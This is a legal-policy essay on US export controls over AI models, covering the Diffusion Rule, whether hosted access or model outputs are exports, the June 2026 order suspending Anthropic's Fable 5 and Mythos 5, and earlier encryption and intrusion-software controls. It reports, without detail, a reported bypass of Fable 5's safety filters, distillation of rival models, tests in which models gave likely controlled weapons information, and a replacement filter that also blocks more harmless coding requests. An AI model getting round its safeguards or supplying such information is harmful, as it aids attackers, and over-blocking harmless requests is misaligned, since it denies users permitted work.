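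It is unclear whether all openly released weights meet the requirement that nothing restricts their further dissemination. A licence that forbids using a model to plan attacks still lets people pass the model on. Other terms are harder to reconcile with the requirement, such as Meta's refusal to license Llama 4's image-reading models to people and companies based in the EU. A strict official could decide that these weights are not published, although thousands of people have them. A developer that imposed such terms and also claimed the exclusion for published material would be stretching it.

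Harvard Law Review stretches the exclusion for published material further by suggesting that Anthropic could plausibly rely on section 734.7 to keep its hosted models outside export controls. The public could use those models but could not obtain the weights, so it is hard to see what Anthropic had published.

BIS has limited the exclusion for published material before. Some published encryption software remains under the EAR, and so do files posted online that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a gun. BIS could add a similar limit for the weights of dangerous models. Developers would then raise the free-speech objections that encryption programmers raised in the 1990s.

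### The list entry for weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS created a separate category for model weights, 4E091, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The category covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers had not published the weights) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS chose the amount of computation because it considered this a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

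BIS controlled a model's weights but not its design or code, because these are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while weights are costly to produce. Exporters needed a licence for every destination. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) lists 18 places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, for which BIS would normally approve an application. It would normally refuse applications for other destinations. Companies with headquarters in the 18 listed places could often receive weights under an exception to the licence requirement.

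The rule also applied to weights made abroad. BIS already claimed authority over some foreign goods if the plant that made them used certain American equipment. The new rule extended this to weights by counting advanced chips as a "major component" of a plant and the weights as the plant's product. A French company that trained a closed model in Paris on American chips would therefore have needed a US licence or an exception to send the weights anywhere.

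Renting computers was another gap. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* reports that BIS said in 2023 it was concerned China might rent computing power to get around the chip rules, and takes this as an admission that the rules did not cover rental. With weights on the list, BIS could presume that a cloud provider that helped a Chinese company train such a model would end up exporting the weights to that company.

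Open-weight models stayed outside the category because published material is excluded. The result is odd from a safety point of view, since a developer needed permission to send its weights to one laboratory in Brazil under tight security but could release them to the whole world without it. BIS had an argument for the distinction, because controlling something that anyone can download is futile, but that doesn't justify leaving the first release uncontrolled.

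Sources disagree about what happened to the rule. Rozenshtein wrote that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, while the Harvard Law Review dates the rescission to May 2025. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS issued a press release announcing that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, however, and the paragraph on foreign-made weights was still there on 17 August 2026.

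A compliance adviser quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) would still have told clients to follow the published rule. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and that exporters should bear in mind that the government has five years to bring a case.

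Commerce formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The repeal also removed 4E091, the category for model weights, leaving them without an entry of their own. The category was on the books for about 22 months, but BIS gave up enforcing it before anyone had to comply. During that time, in June 2026, Commerce took a more drastic step than the published rule had, using a letter to a single company.

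### Has a user who gets an answer received an export?

Suppose a developer keeps its model's weights on a server in Virginia, and a user in Lyon asks the model to fix a spreadsheet. The answer goes to France, but it contains nothing sensitive, and the weights stay in Virginia. The dispute is whether the developer has also exported the model.

For years, BIS guidance suggested that using a model remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which companies have relied widely. They treat remote access to software in the cloud as not an export, provided that the customer doesn't receive technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026. They don't bind BIS as a regulation would, and under section 734.3(d) nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a ruling that an item is subject to the EAR. But they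 are long-standing, which counts in their favour after *Loper Bright*. Congress also passed ECRA in 2018, when all three opinions were public, and did not clearly reject them.

The current definition of release is another obstacle to treating use of a model as an export. It requires someone to see technology or source code, and a person typing questions into a chatbot sees neither the weights nor the code. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release of the model.

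It also draws on the exclusion for object code. Given time, an engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet BIS doesn't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. On this argument, the possibility of slowly extracting a model's abilities through its answers shouldn't make using the model an export either. The analogy is better for foreign users inside the United States than for those abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export, although the user in Lyon hasn't received any object code.

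The Diffusion Rule suggests that in 2025 BIS did not consider a model's answers to foreign customers to be exports of the model. In the rule, BIS observed that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve those customers well, and it set conditions on storing the weights there. Those conditions would have been strange if every answer were already an export of the model.

### The case for controlling access

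The government's best argument for treating the use of a model as an export rests on the purpose of the controls. A hostile intelligence service that can query a model all day gains much of what it would gain from the weights, though the provider can still refuse some requests and close the account. When BIS wrote its first cloud opinion in 2009, it had in mind customers who rented computing power or ran ordinary programs remotely. Those customers could not ask the service to find an unknown flaw in someone's network, so an official could fairly say that the old opinions dealt with a different kind of service.

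Distillation makes the argument more concrete. A company sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which can pass on some of the original's ability without anyone copying the weights. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories did this with its models, so it can't easily dismiss the risk. But distillation takes a great many answers, so the spreadsheet user in Lyon is no threat. The risk supports limits on bulk use, or on accounts linked to rival laboratories, far better than it supports a licence for every foreign user. The argument also still concerns the effects of using a model, while the definition of release depends on what a person sees.

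Government lawyers might find firmer support in section 734.19(b), which BIS added in December 2024. Under it, a software key that lets someone use a program needs the same authorisation as the program. An account with an AI company also lets someone use a program, so perhaps the company needs permission to open one for a foreigner. The weakness in this argument is that someone who logs in to a hosted model has no copy of the software, while the provision assumes the customer has one and refers to the "initial export" of software together with its key.

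The textual case against control is stronger, but it may still lose in court.

 

Cremean argues that courts tend to uphold agencies' export decisions, because they touch on national security.

### When the answer itself is controlled technology

Another theory treats the model's output, rather than the model itself, as the export. If a foreign user asks for help with a missile guidance system and the model supplies it, the company has sent that information abroad, much as an engineer does by email. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law covers this, because the definition of technology depends on what the information is for, not on who or what produced it. The same goes for the State Department's separate rules on weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

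The article reports that the Law Reform Institute, working with an ITAR specialist, asked models from four leading American developers plain questions without trying to bypass their safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapon. The testers did not build anything from the answers, so they don't know whether the instructions would work, and no agency ruled on whether the information was controlled. The test shows that the problem exists but doesn't measure its size.

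The control list covers information only if it is "required", which BIS defines as peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. In BIS's example, a product is controlled only if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Methods A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399, and adding D and E gets it to 400 or more, so only D and E are "required". A model that explains A, B and C to a foreign user has therefore released nothing the list controls, even if the user couldn't have started without them.

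A company would also point out that its model learned from public sources, and that published information is exempt. Just Security answers that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that appears in none of its sources, and that a private answer to one person is not publication. The second point is convincing, but the first is harder to apply because someone would have to decide when a combination of published facts becomes new technology. The same question applies to human consultants, but a model can answer millions of strangers a day.

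If the theory is right, the exporter is most likely the company that runs the model, since it decides who gets access. Civil liability is strict, so the company isn't automatically excused if a user tricks the model. Yet experts can need hours to classify one piece of information, and the answer depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. A company also has to consider its foreign employees, who may use early versions without the public safeguards. For them, Just Security recommends the technology control plans that universities and defence contractors already use, with logging, screening and training.

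The theory has a better basis in the text than treating access as a release, but it covers only particular answers. Rozenshtein thinks it could arguably reach answers that help with cyberattacks, but that a ban on all foreign access would also require proof that the company's filters can't stop the dangerous answers. The Harvard Law Review objects that answers nobody has yet asked for are at most potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

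### New authority over remote access

The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending on 30 June. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is some evidence of that, but judges give little weight to a bill that only one chamber has passed when they interpret an older statute, and legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has.

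The bill applies to items subject to the EAR, so someone would still have to show that weights are software or technology. Published weights would remain outside the EAR, so BIS could restrict foreign access to closed models on American servers but not to open-weight models on the same servers.

In November 2026 BIS began to control some remote access without the bill. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The condition applies to the shipment of the chips, which is clearly an export. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around chip controls through data centres in third countries.

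The method avoids stretching the meaning of "export", but it deals with rented computers, which a Chinese company might use to train its own model. It doesn't restrict the company from querying an American model. It also may not cover data centres inside the United States, since nobody exports the chips in them. The bill would fill both gaps if it became law.

### Where China's draft draws the line

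On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers in Singapore, but not to serve the same Singaporean customers from servers in China.

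This is close to the position BIS took in its cloud opinions, except that the Chinese drafters wrote it specifically for AI models. Companies can tell in advance whether the draft covers what they do. But it does nothing about distillation or dangerous answers to foreign users, even though the commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its aims. The list is not yet final, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance.

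## What happened when export law was used to cut off two models in June 2026?

Under BIS's cloud opinions, using software remotely was not an export. The Commerce Department took the opposite position on 12 June 2026 in a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it now needed a licence to export or transfer Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any country or to any "foreign person". In the export rules, that term covers nearly everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order applied to a Canadian student in Boston, for example, and to some of Anthropic's own engineers.

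Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which has filters that block many cybersecurity requests. A small group of partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, to help them defend networks.

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which BIS sends to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers, and HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) mentions letters to Nvidia about China as recently as 2025. But Commerce had never before used one to control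 who could use a commercial AI service.

The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night and left its other models on.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of named partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not exempt Fable 5. For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use the less restricted version of the model but not the safer one. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick explained on X that the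 government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

### How serious was the flaw?

A report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, triggered the cutoff. It described a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the two sides disagreed about how much this mattered.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's account. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks said the flaw would give users the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the export order was a reluctant last resort.

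Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, described the findings as a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities and said the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company later added that the report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and that every other model it tried could produce it too, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting the company.

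Anthropic's tests are the most detailed evidence available, although the company had an interest in the result. They show only that other models could match what was in Amazon's report. Officials could reasonably worry about what else the same weakness might expose. By Anthropic's own description, Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model, so a weakness in Fable's filters matters more than a similar one in a less capable product. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of these special abilities, and the government never published an assessment that would let outsiders check.

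### The two legal grounds

Commerce cited section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and section 744.22(b) of the EAR. The ECRA provision allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. One example it lists is informing a person that a licence is required, which supports the form of the government's order. But the provision applies to technology that the government has already identified under an earlier part of the same section, through an interagency process with a period for public comment. Commerce had announced no such finding about the two models, which were three days old. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick about this, including what authority the department had relied on if it had skipped the process.

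Section 744.22(b) requires no such process. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of anything the EAR cover if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's letter asserted that risk but gave no supporting facts. The order went beyond the listed countries to cover every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the risk a factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

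The government has a fair answer to the criticism that the ban was too broad. A ban limited to the listed countries would have been easy to get around, since a Russian intelligence officer would be unlikely to register from Moscow. Even *The Fable Fiasco*, a hostile account from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that people can open accounts with little more than an email address and easily disguise their location. But the same is true of every online service, so this reasoning would turn a rule about a few countries' spies into a power over anything Americans offer to foreigners online. The worldwide ban would also have had gaps, since nothing in it stopped an American from passing on the models' answers.

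Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the government's legal framework "at least a facially plausible" one, while Harvard Law Review called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Their views are closer than these phrases suggest, because Rozenshtein also thought it far from clear that ordinary remote use of a model was an export. He was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess what it controlled.

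The published text made the government's position harder to defend. It listed the two models as the controlled items and did not mention particular answers, so it did not rely on the theory that a dangerous answer is itself an export, which Rozenshtein had thought might reach ordinary users. The weights weren't being sent anywhere, which left only access to the models, and the existing definition of "release" does not comfortably cover access. The key sentence, as Bloomberg quoted it, required a licence for "export" and "transfer" of the models and didn't mention access. A company willing to take more risk might have replied that its hosted service exported nothing, and cited BIS's cloud opinions, but the letter also included criminal penalties, and Anthropic complied first.

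Some lawyers thought the order was a bad fit, but Loveless, an export lawyer, finds the government's case persuasive in the short commentary *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that when officials fear foreigners are about to gain a dangerous capability, it is safer to stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. This is a good argument for a short emergency power, but a weaker one for the claim that Congress had already granted such a power over hosted models.

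### How the government reached the decision

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but is-informed letters don't need their formal agreement. BIS could therefore impose the licence requirement with less outside scrutiny than a single licence application would get.

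Kessler would not confirm or deny reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned senior officials. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. BIS doesn't do such evaluations itself, and he said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body elsewhere in Commerce, does them. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the repaired ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own specialists rated the safeguards highly even before the repair. They may still have thought the remaining risk too great, but Commerce has not said so.

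The four House members had asked about much of this on 18 June. They wanted to know who had evaluated the models, whether other companies' models could do the same things, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it had to do to get the restriction lifted. They asked for answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick sent Anthropic the second letter. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation doesn't necessarily bring more security.

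Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power in an essay only days before the letter arrived. The company objected to the lack of a statutory process with technical evidence and a fair hearing. Its view of the process deserves some skepticism because it was the company under restriction, but the lawmakers asked about much the same issues.

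### Who bore the costs

Most of the people who lost access had no connection with the risk. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. Customers that had built products on Fable 5 had to find another model or wait. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of those customers, explains that typical contracts give credits for short technical failures and a right to terminate for very long ones, but did not provide for an 18-day shutdown by government order, which fell in between. Commerce gave these customers no notice and did not ask for their views.

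The order also hindered some of the people best placed to judge the risk. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to both models while it was evaluating them. Anthropic's foreign researchers could not legally work with Fable 5 while the company was repairing it.

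The damage abroad is harder to measure. R Street called the episode an advertisement for other countries to build their own AI. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that allies already see American export decisions as unpredictable, and that every sudden pause pushes customers towards Chinese models that are cheaper and nearly as good. A press report reposted by Rep. Liccardo's office also described a loss of trust around the world. These are mostly the judgments of Americans who disliked the order, and none includes a count of customers who left. Such losses are still plausible, because a foreign hospital or bank that had chosen Fable 5 learned that Washington could turn it off on a Friday evening, whether or not the government was right about the flaw.

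Anthropic shut down both models completely, although the letter left US citizens and permanent residents free to use them. R Street thinks the company could not have complied any other way. That is convincing for the first night, but less so for the following two and a half weeks, when Anthropic might have been able to verify some American users. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks in passing that the full shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Still, the government knew it was dealing with a mass-market service, and a rule that requires proof of nationality from every user was bound to cut off many Americans as well.

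### A lawsuit without a ruling

The first challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. Legion called the harm existential because its competitors would pull ahead while it waited.

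Its complaint argued that the order exceeded every statute the government might rely on. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, which applies to claims of vast power. That argument was uncertain because the tariff ruling in February had left open how the doctrine applies to foreign affairs outside taxation. The narrower argument, that letting someone type questions into a model is not an export of the model, had more support in the text.

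Legion also faced a procedural obstacle, because ECRA exempts most of Commerce's actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions people normally use to sue agencies. A plaintiff therefore generally has to show that the department acted outside its powers altogether or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it made a legal mistake.

No judge ruled on any of these issues. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms that Legion dropped the case once access returned. Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had always been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process, but a lawsuit cannot continue on an abstract question alone. Anthropic was not a party, and while the suit was pending it said it was grateful to the administration for working to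 resolve the matter quickly. A company that needs a licence from Commerce, and expects to need its goodwill again, has strong reasons to negotiate, which can take weeks rather than the months a court case would take. Courts are therefore unlikely to review is-informed letters, even when their legal basis is weak.

### How the tool performed

Export law was the fastest tool available to the government. According to Rasser, the letter came about a day after Amazon's finding, and the models were off within hours. By contrast, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule formally took effect but never did in practice. The speed mattered only because Anthropic had kept the weights on its own servers.

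The order also led Anthropic to train a new filter that, by the company's own measurement, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it blocks harmless requests for coding help more often too. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warning of serious flaws. Some of this built on existing cooperation. A supporter of the order can reasonably count the filter as a success, although no one can know how quickly Anthropic would have built it if Commerce had simply asked again.

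The order was imprecise, more because of the legal category than because of the drafting. The government worried that someone could get past Fable's filters, which an American criminal could do as easily as a foreign one. Export law sorts people by nationality and destination, so the order restricted harmless foreigners but not dangerous Americans, who lost access only when Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. The letter of 26 June shows that Commerce could be more precise, by naming organisations it trusted. Such a list suits Mythos 5, which had few users to begin with, but would not work for a public chatbot.

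Little is on record about the government's reasons for the order. Anthropic received the wording of a legal test without the facts behind it, and the public had to rely on a leaked copy. The government may have had good reason to keep information about a live security flaw secret. That would justify withholding the technical details, but not the criteria for lifting the order, which the lawmakers also asked for.

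The most troubling question is whether the government treated companies consistently, because the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Fortune reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after a request from the administration, which is some evidence of consistent treatment. But OpenAI got a request before release, while Anthropic got an order three days after release, and Commerce has not explained the difference. Sacks's claim that Anthropic had refused an earlier request would explain it, if true. The House members asked Lutnick when the department had first contacted Anthropic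 and whether it had asked for a voluntary pause.

### Since June

In its letter of 30 June, Commerce reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, the letter listed three commitments: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce did not say what would count as a breach or promise a hearing before reimposing the requirement.

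In July, Kessler extended the threat to other companies. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to share new frontier models with the government voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. A committee member asked what would make the next company come forward. Kessler said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't. HSF Kramer had already asked how voluntary the process was.

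BIS had not turned the June letter into a general rule by the time Kessler testified, and no similar letter to another AI developer had become public. BIS sends these letters privately, so others could exist. The two export rules BIS issued in November 2026 didn't adopt the letter's interpretation either, so the regulations still don't explicitly classify using a hosted model as an export.

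## How did earlier export controls on encryption and hacking tools fare?

US officials applied export law to software on the internet long before the letter to Anthropic. In the 1990s they enforced arms-export rules against people who published encryption programs, and from 2013 they tried to control hacking tools without stopping the researchers who defend networks. Both controls became much narrower, but only after years, and no final court ruling forced either change.

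### How encryption became a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of its history, governments and armies kept the science to themselves, and US law treated it as military technology. The Arms Export Control Act lets the President designate "defense articles", which the State Department describes in the US Munitions List. In the early 1990s the list included tanks, body armour and software capable of keeping information secret. The list named such software outright, so it covered civilian programs too, but this strained the statute's term "defense article", which now applied to a program that a lawyer might use to protect email to a client.

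The government restricted encryption exports because its intelligence agencies listened to foreign communications, which good encryption would prevent. A State Department official told the courts that foreign armies had long used encryption to hide their messages, and that terrorists and drug smugglers could do the same.

The first big test involved Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program by the American programmer Philip Zimmermann that appeared on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, in June 1991. Exporting such a program without a licence was a felony, and federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*. Zimmermann maintained that other people had posted the program. In January 1996 the prosecutors closed the case and declined to give reasons. In *News Release*, his lawyer, Dubois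 (1996), guessed that the government may not have wanted to risk a ruling that posting a program on an American site is not an export. He also warned readers not to conclude that exporting encryption was now legal.

### The book and the disk

In February 1994, Philip Karn, an American engineer, asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code for several encryption methods. The department replied within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classified the disk as a defense article. He lost two internal appeals, the second in June 1995.

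Karn sued and lost again in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Congress had barred judges from reviewing the designation of defense articles, and Judge Richey read the bar to cover both the list itself and the decision that a particular disk fits it. Karn also argued that the code was exempt from the arms rules because it was in the public domain. The government answered that the exemption covered only "technical data" and that cryptographic software did not count as such. Whether Karn could use the exemption therefore depended on how the code was classified, much as an exporter's duties today can depend on whether weights are classified as technology or software.

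Karn could still raise constitutional claims despite the bar on review. Richey assumed that source code with a programmer's comments counts as speech, but found that the government was restricting the disk for what it could do rather than for any idea in it. He therefore applied the lenient test that the Supreme Court had used in 1968 to uphold a ban on burning draft cards. Under that test, the government needed an important interest and a restriction no broader than that interest required. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to consider this because he saw it as a challenge to the President's foreign policy.

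The judge considered it rational to treat the book and the disk differently because Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. It did, but anyone with a scanner or a typist could overcome the difference. Foreign governments had both, so the rule mainly inconvenienced people who wanted to publish or sell software openly.

### A new agency and two appeal rulings

In November 1996 President Clinton moved export controls on civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The White House (1996) explained that many people now used encryption for legitimate privacy, that the encryption market mattered to the economy, and that Commerce could adequately protect national security. The export statute had lapsed in 1994, so Clinton relied on the same emergency powers act that the Supreme Court examined in the 2026 tariff case.

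Exporters gained less than they had hoped. Commerce wrote a special definition of "export" for encryption software that included putting a program on the internet, unless the publisher took adequate precautions against transfers abroad. It also denied encryption software the exclusion for publicly available programs. Printed code stayed exempt, though the government reserved the right to restrict code that was easy to scan. These rules were severe, but Commerce at least changed the text of the regulations to impose them, which it did not do before writing to Anthropic in June 2026.

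Two academics challenged the export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a former doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper on it, its source code (fewer than four printed pages) and instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, then exempted the paper years later. Bernstein meant Snuffle partly as a political point. The rules restricted encryption but not hash functions, a related kind of mathematical tool, and he showed how to turn a hash function into an encryption method.

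Bernstein won by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations, and that the First Amendment can protect code even if a machine can use it. A system for licensing such material therefore had to limit officials' discretion, and the export rules barely did. Officials could refuse a licence if they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred a case to the President, and no court could review the result. Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive.

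Judge Nelson's argument in dissent applies well to AI. He accepted that academics sometimes use code to communicate, but thought that nearly everyone who obtains encryption software wants it to do something, so exporting it was more like supplying a machine than publishing an article. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

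The Justice Department asked for a rehearing, and in September 1999 the Ninth Circuit granted it and withdrew the opinion. The most quoted opinion on code as speech is therefore not binding on any court. The government relaxed the rules before the new hearing, and the court sent the case back. Bernstein kept arguing that the new rules were too burdensome, but in July 2003 the trial judge decided that he lacked standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

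The other challenger was Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence but might need one for the electronic version. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They also accepted that national security can outweigh this protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it. The ruling still stands, but the judges never applied this test to the encryption rules. The rules had changed during the appeal, so they sent the case back to the lower court.

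### The rules of January 2000

The change had come in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). The bureau, the forerunner of today's BIS, let companies send any encryption product to private users in all destinations. According to the Commerce Department (2000), the rules also relaxed restrictions on posting public source code online and ended the licence requirement for foreign employees of American companies working on encryption in the United States. BIS had to make a similar exception for Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026.

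Court cases probably helped to bring about this correction, but they can't have been the whole cause, because Clinton had already cited the commercial value of encryption in 1996, when the government was winning in court against Karn. The correction came almost six years after Karn asked about his disk and more than eight after PGP appeared on Usenet, and it left some duties in place.

### The control on "intrusion software"

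The controls on hacking tools had a more sympathetic purpose than those on encryption. During the Arab Spring of 2011, activists found that governments were spying on them with European surveillance software. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, to add such tools to its list. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) explains how the wording worked.

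"Intrusion software" meant software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections that also either extracted data or changed a program's normal path of execution so that it ran instructions from outside. Countries controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself. Doing so would have made victims into exporters when a virus spread from their machines.

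The drafters wrote a new term instead of stretching an old one, but it still covered far more than they wanted because it described a technique that both attackers and defenders use. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser usually proves it by writing a small program that makes the browser run instructions from outside. Sending that program to the browser's maker in another country could be an export of controlled technology. Security companies added that some of their protective products hook into other programs and alter them in much the same way.

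In May 2015 BIS proposed a particularly strict US version of the control. The proposal had no exception for security research and removed exemptions that would have covered products on general sale. As Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* explains, Americans would usually have needed a licence to share this know-how with a foreign person, possibly even a colleague in the same office. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told BIS that the text was still too broad and too vague despite the agency's published FAQ. More than a hundred members of Congress asked the White House to intervene.

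BIS gave up its proposal that autumn, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015). The government then had to seek changes to wording that 40 other countries had accepted. It failed in December 2016 and partly succeeded a year later. The 2017 text covers software designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything designed to operate or communicate with it. It exempts technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, and software that only installs updates the owner has authorised. Hinck noted that the broad definition of intrusion software remained.

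The United States took eight years to adopt an acceptable version of the control, and fixing the wording took four of them. BIS adopted the rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. A licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets companies send these tools to most of the world without applying for a licence. The exception generally excludes government users in countries such as China and Russia, and private users there qualify only in limited cases, such as disclosing a vulnerability. It also doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that somebody will use the tool to break into a system without permission.

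During those eight years, US law lacked a control meant to keep spyware from repressive governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) observed that encryption rules already covered many of the same products, so the gap was smaller than it might seem. However, public commenters pointed out the mistakes within two months, before anyone had to comply.

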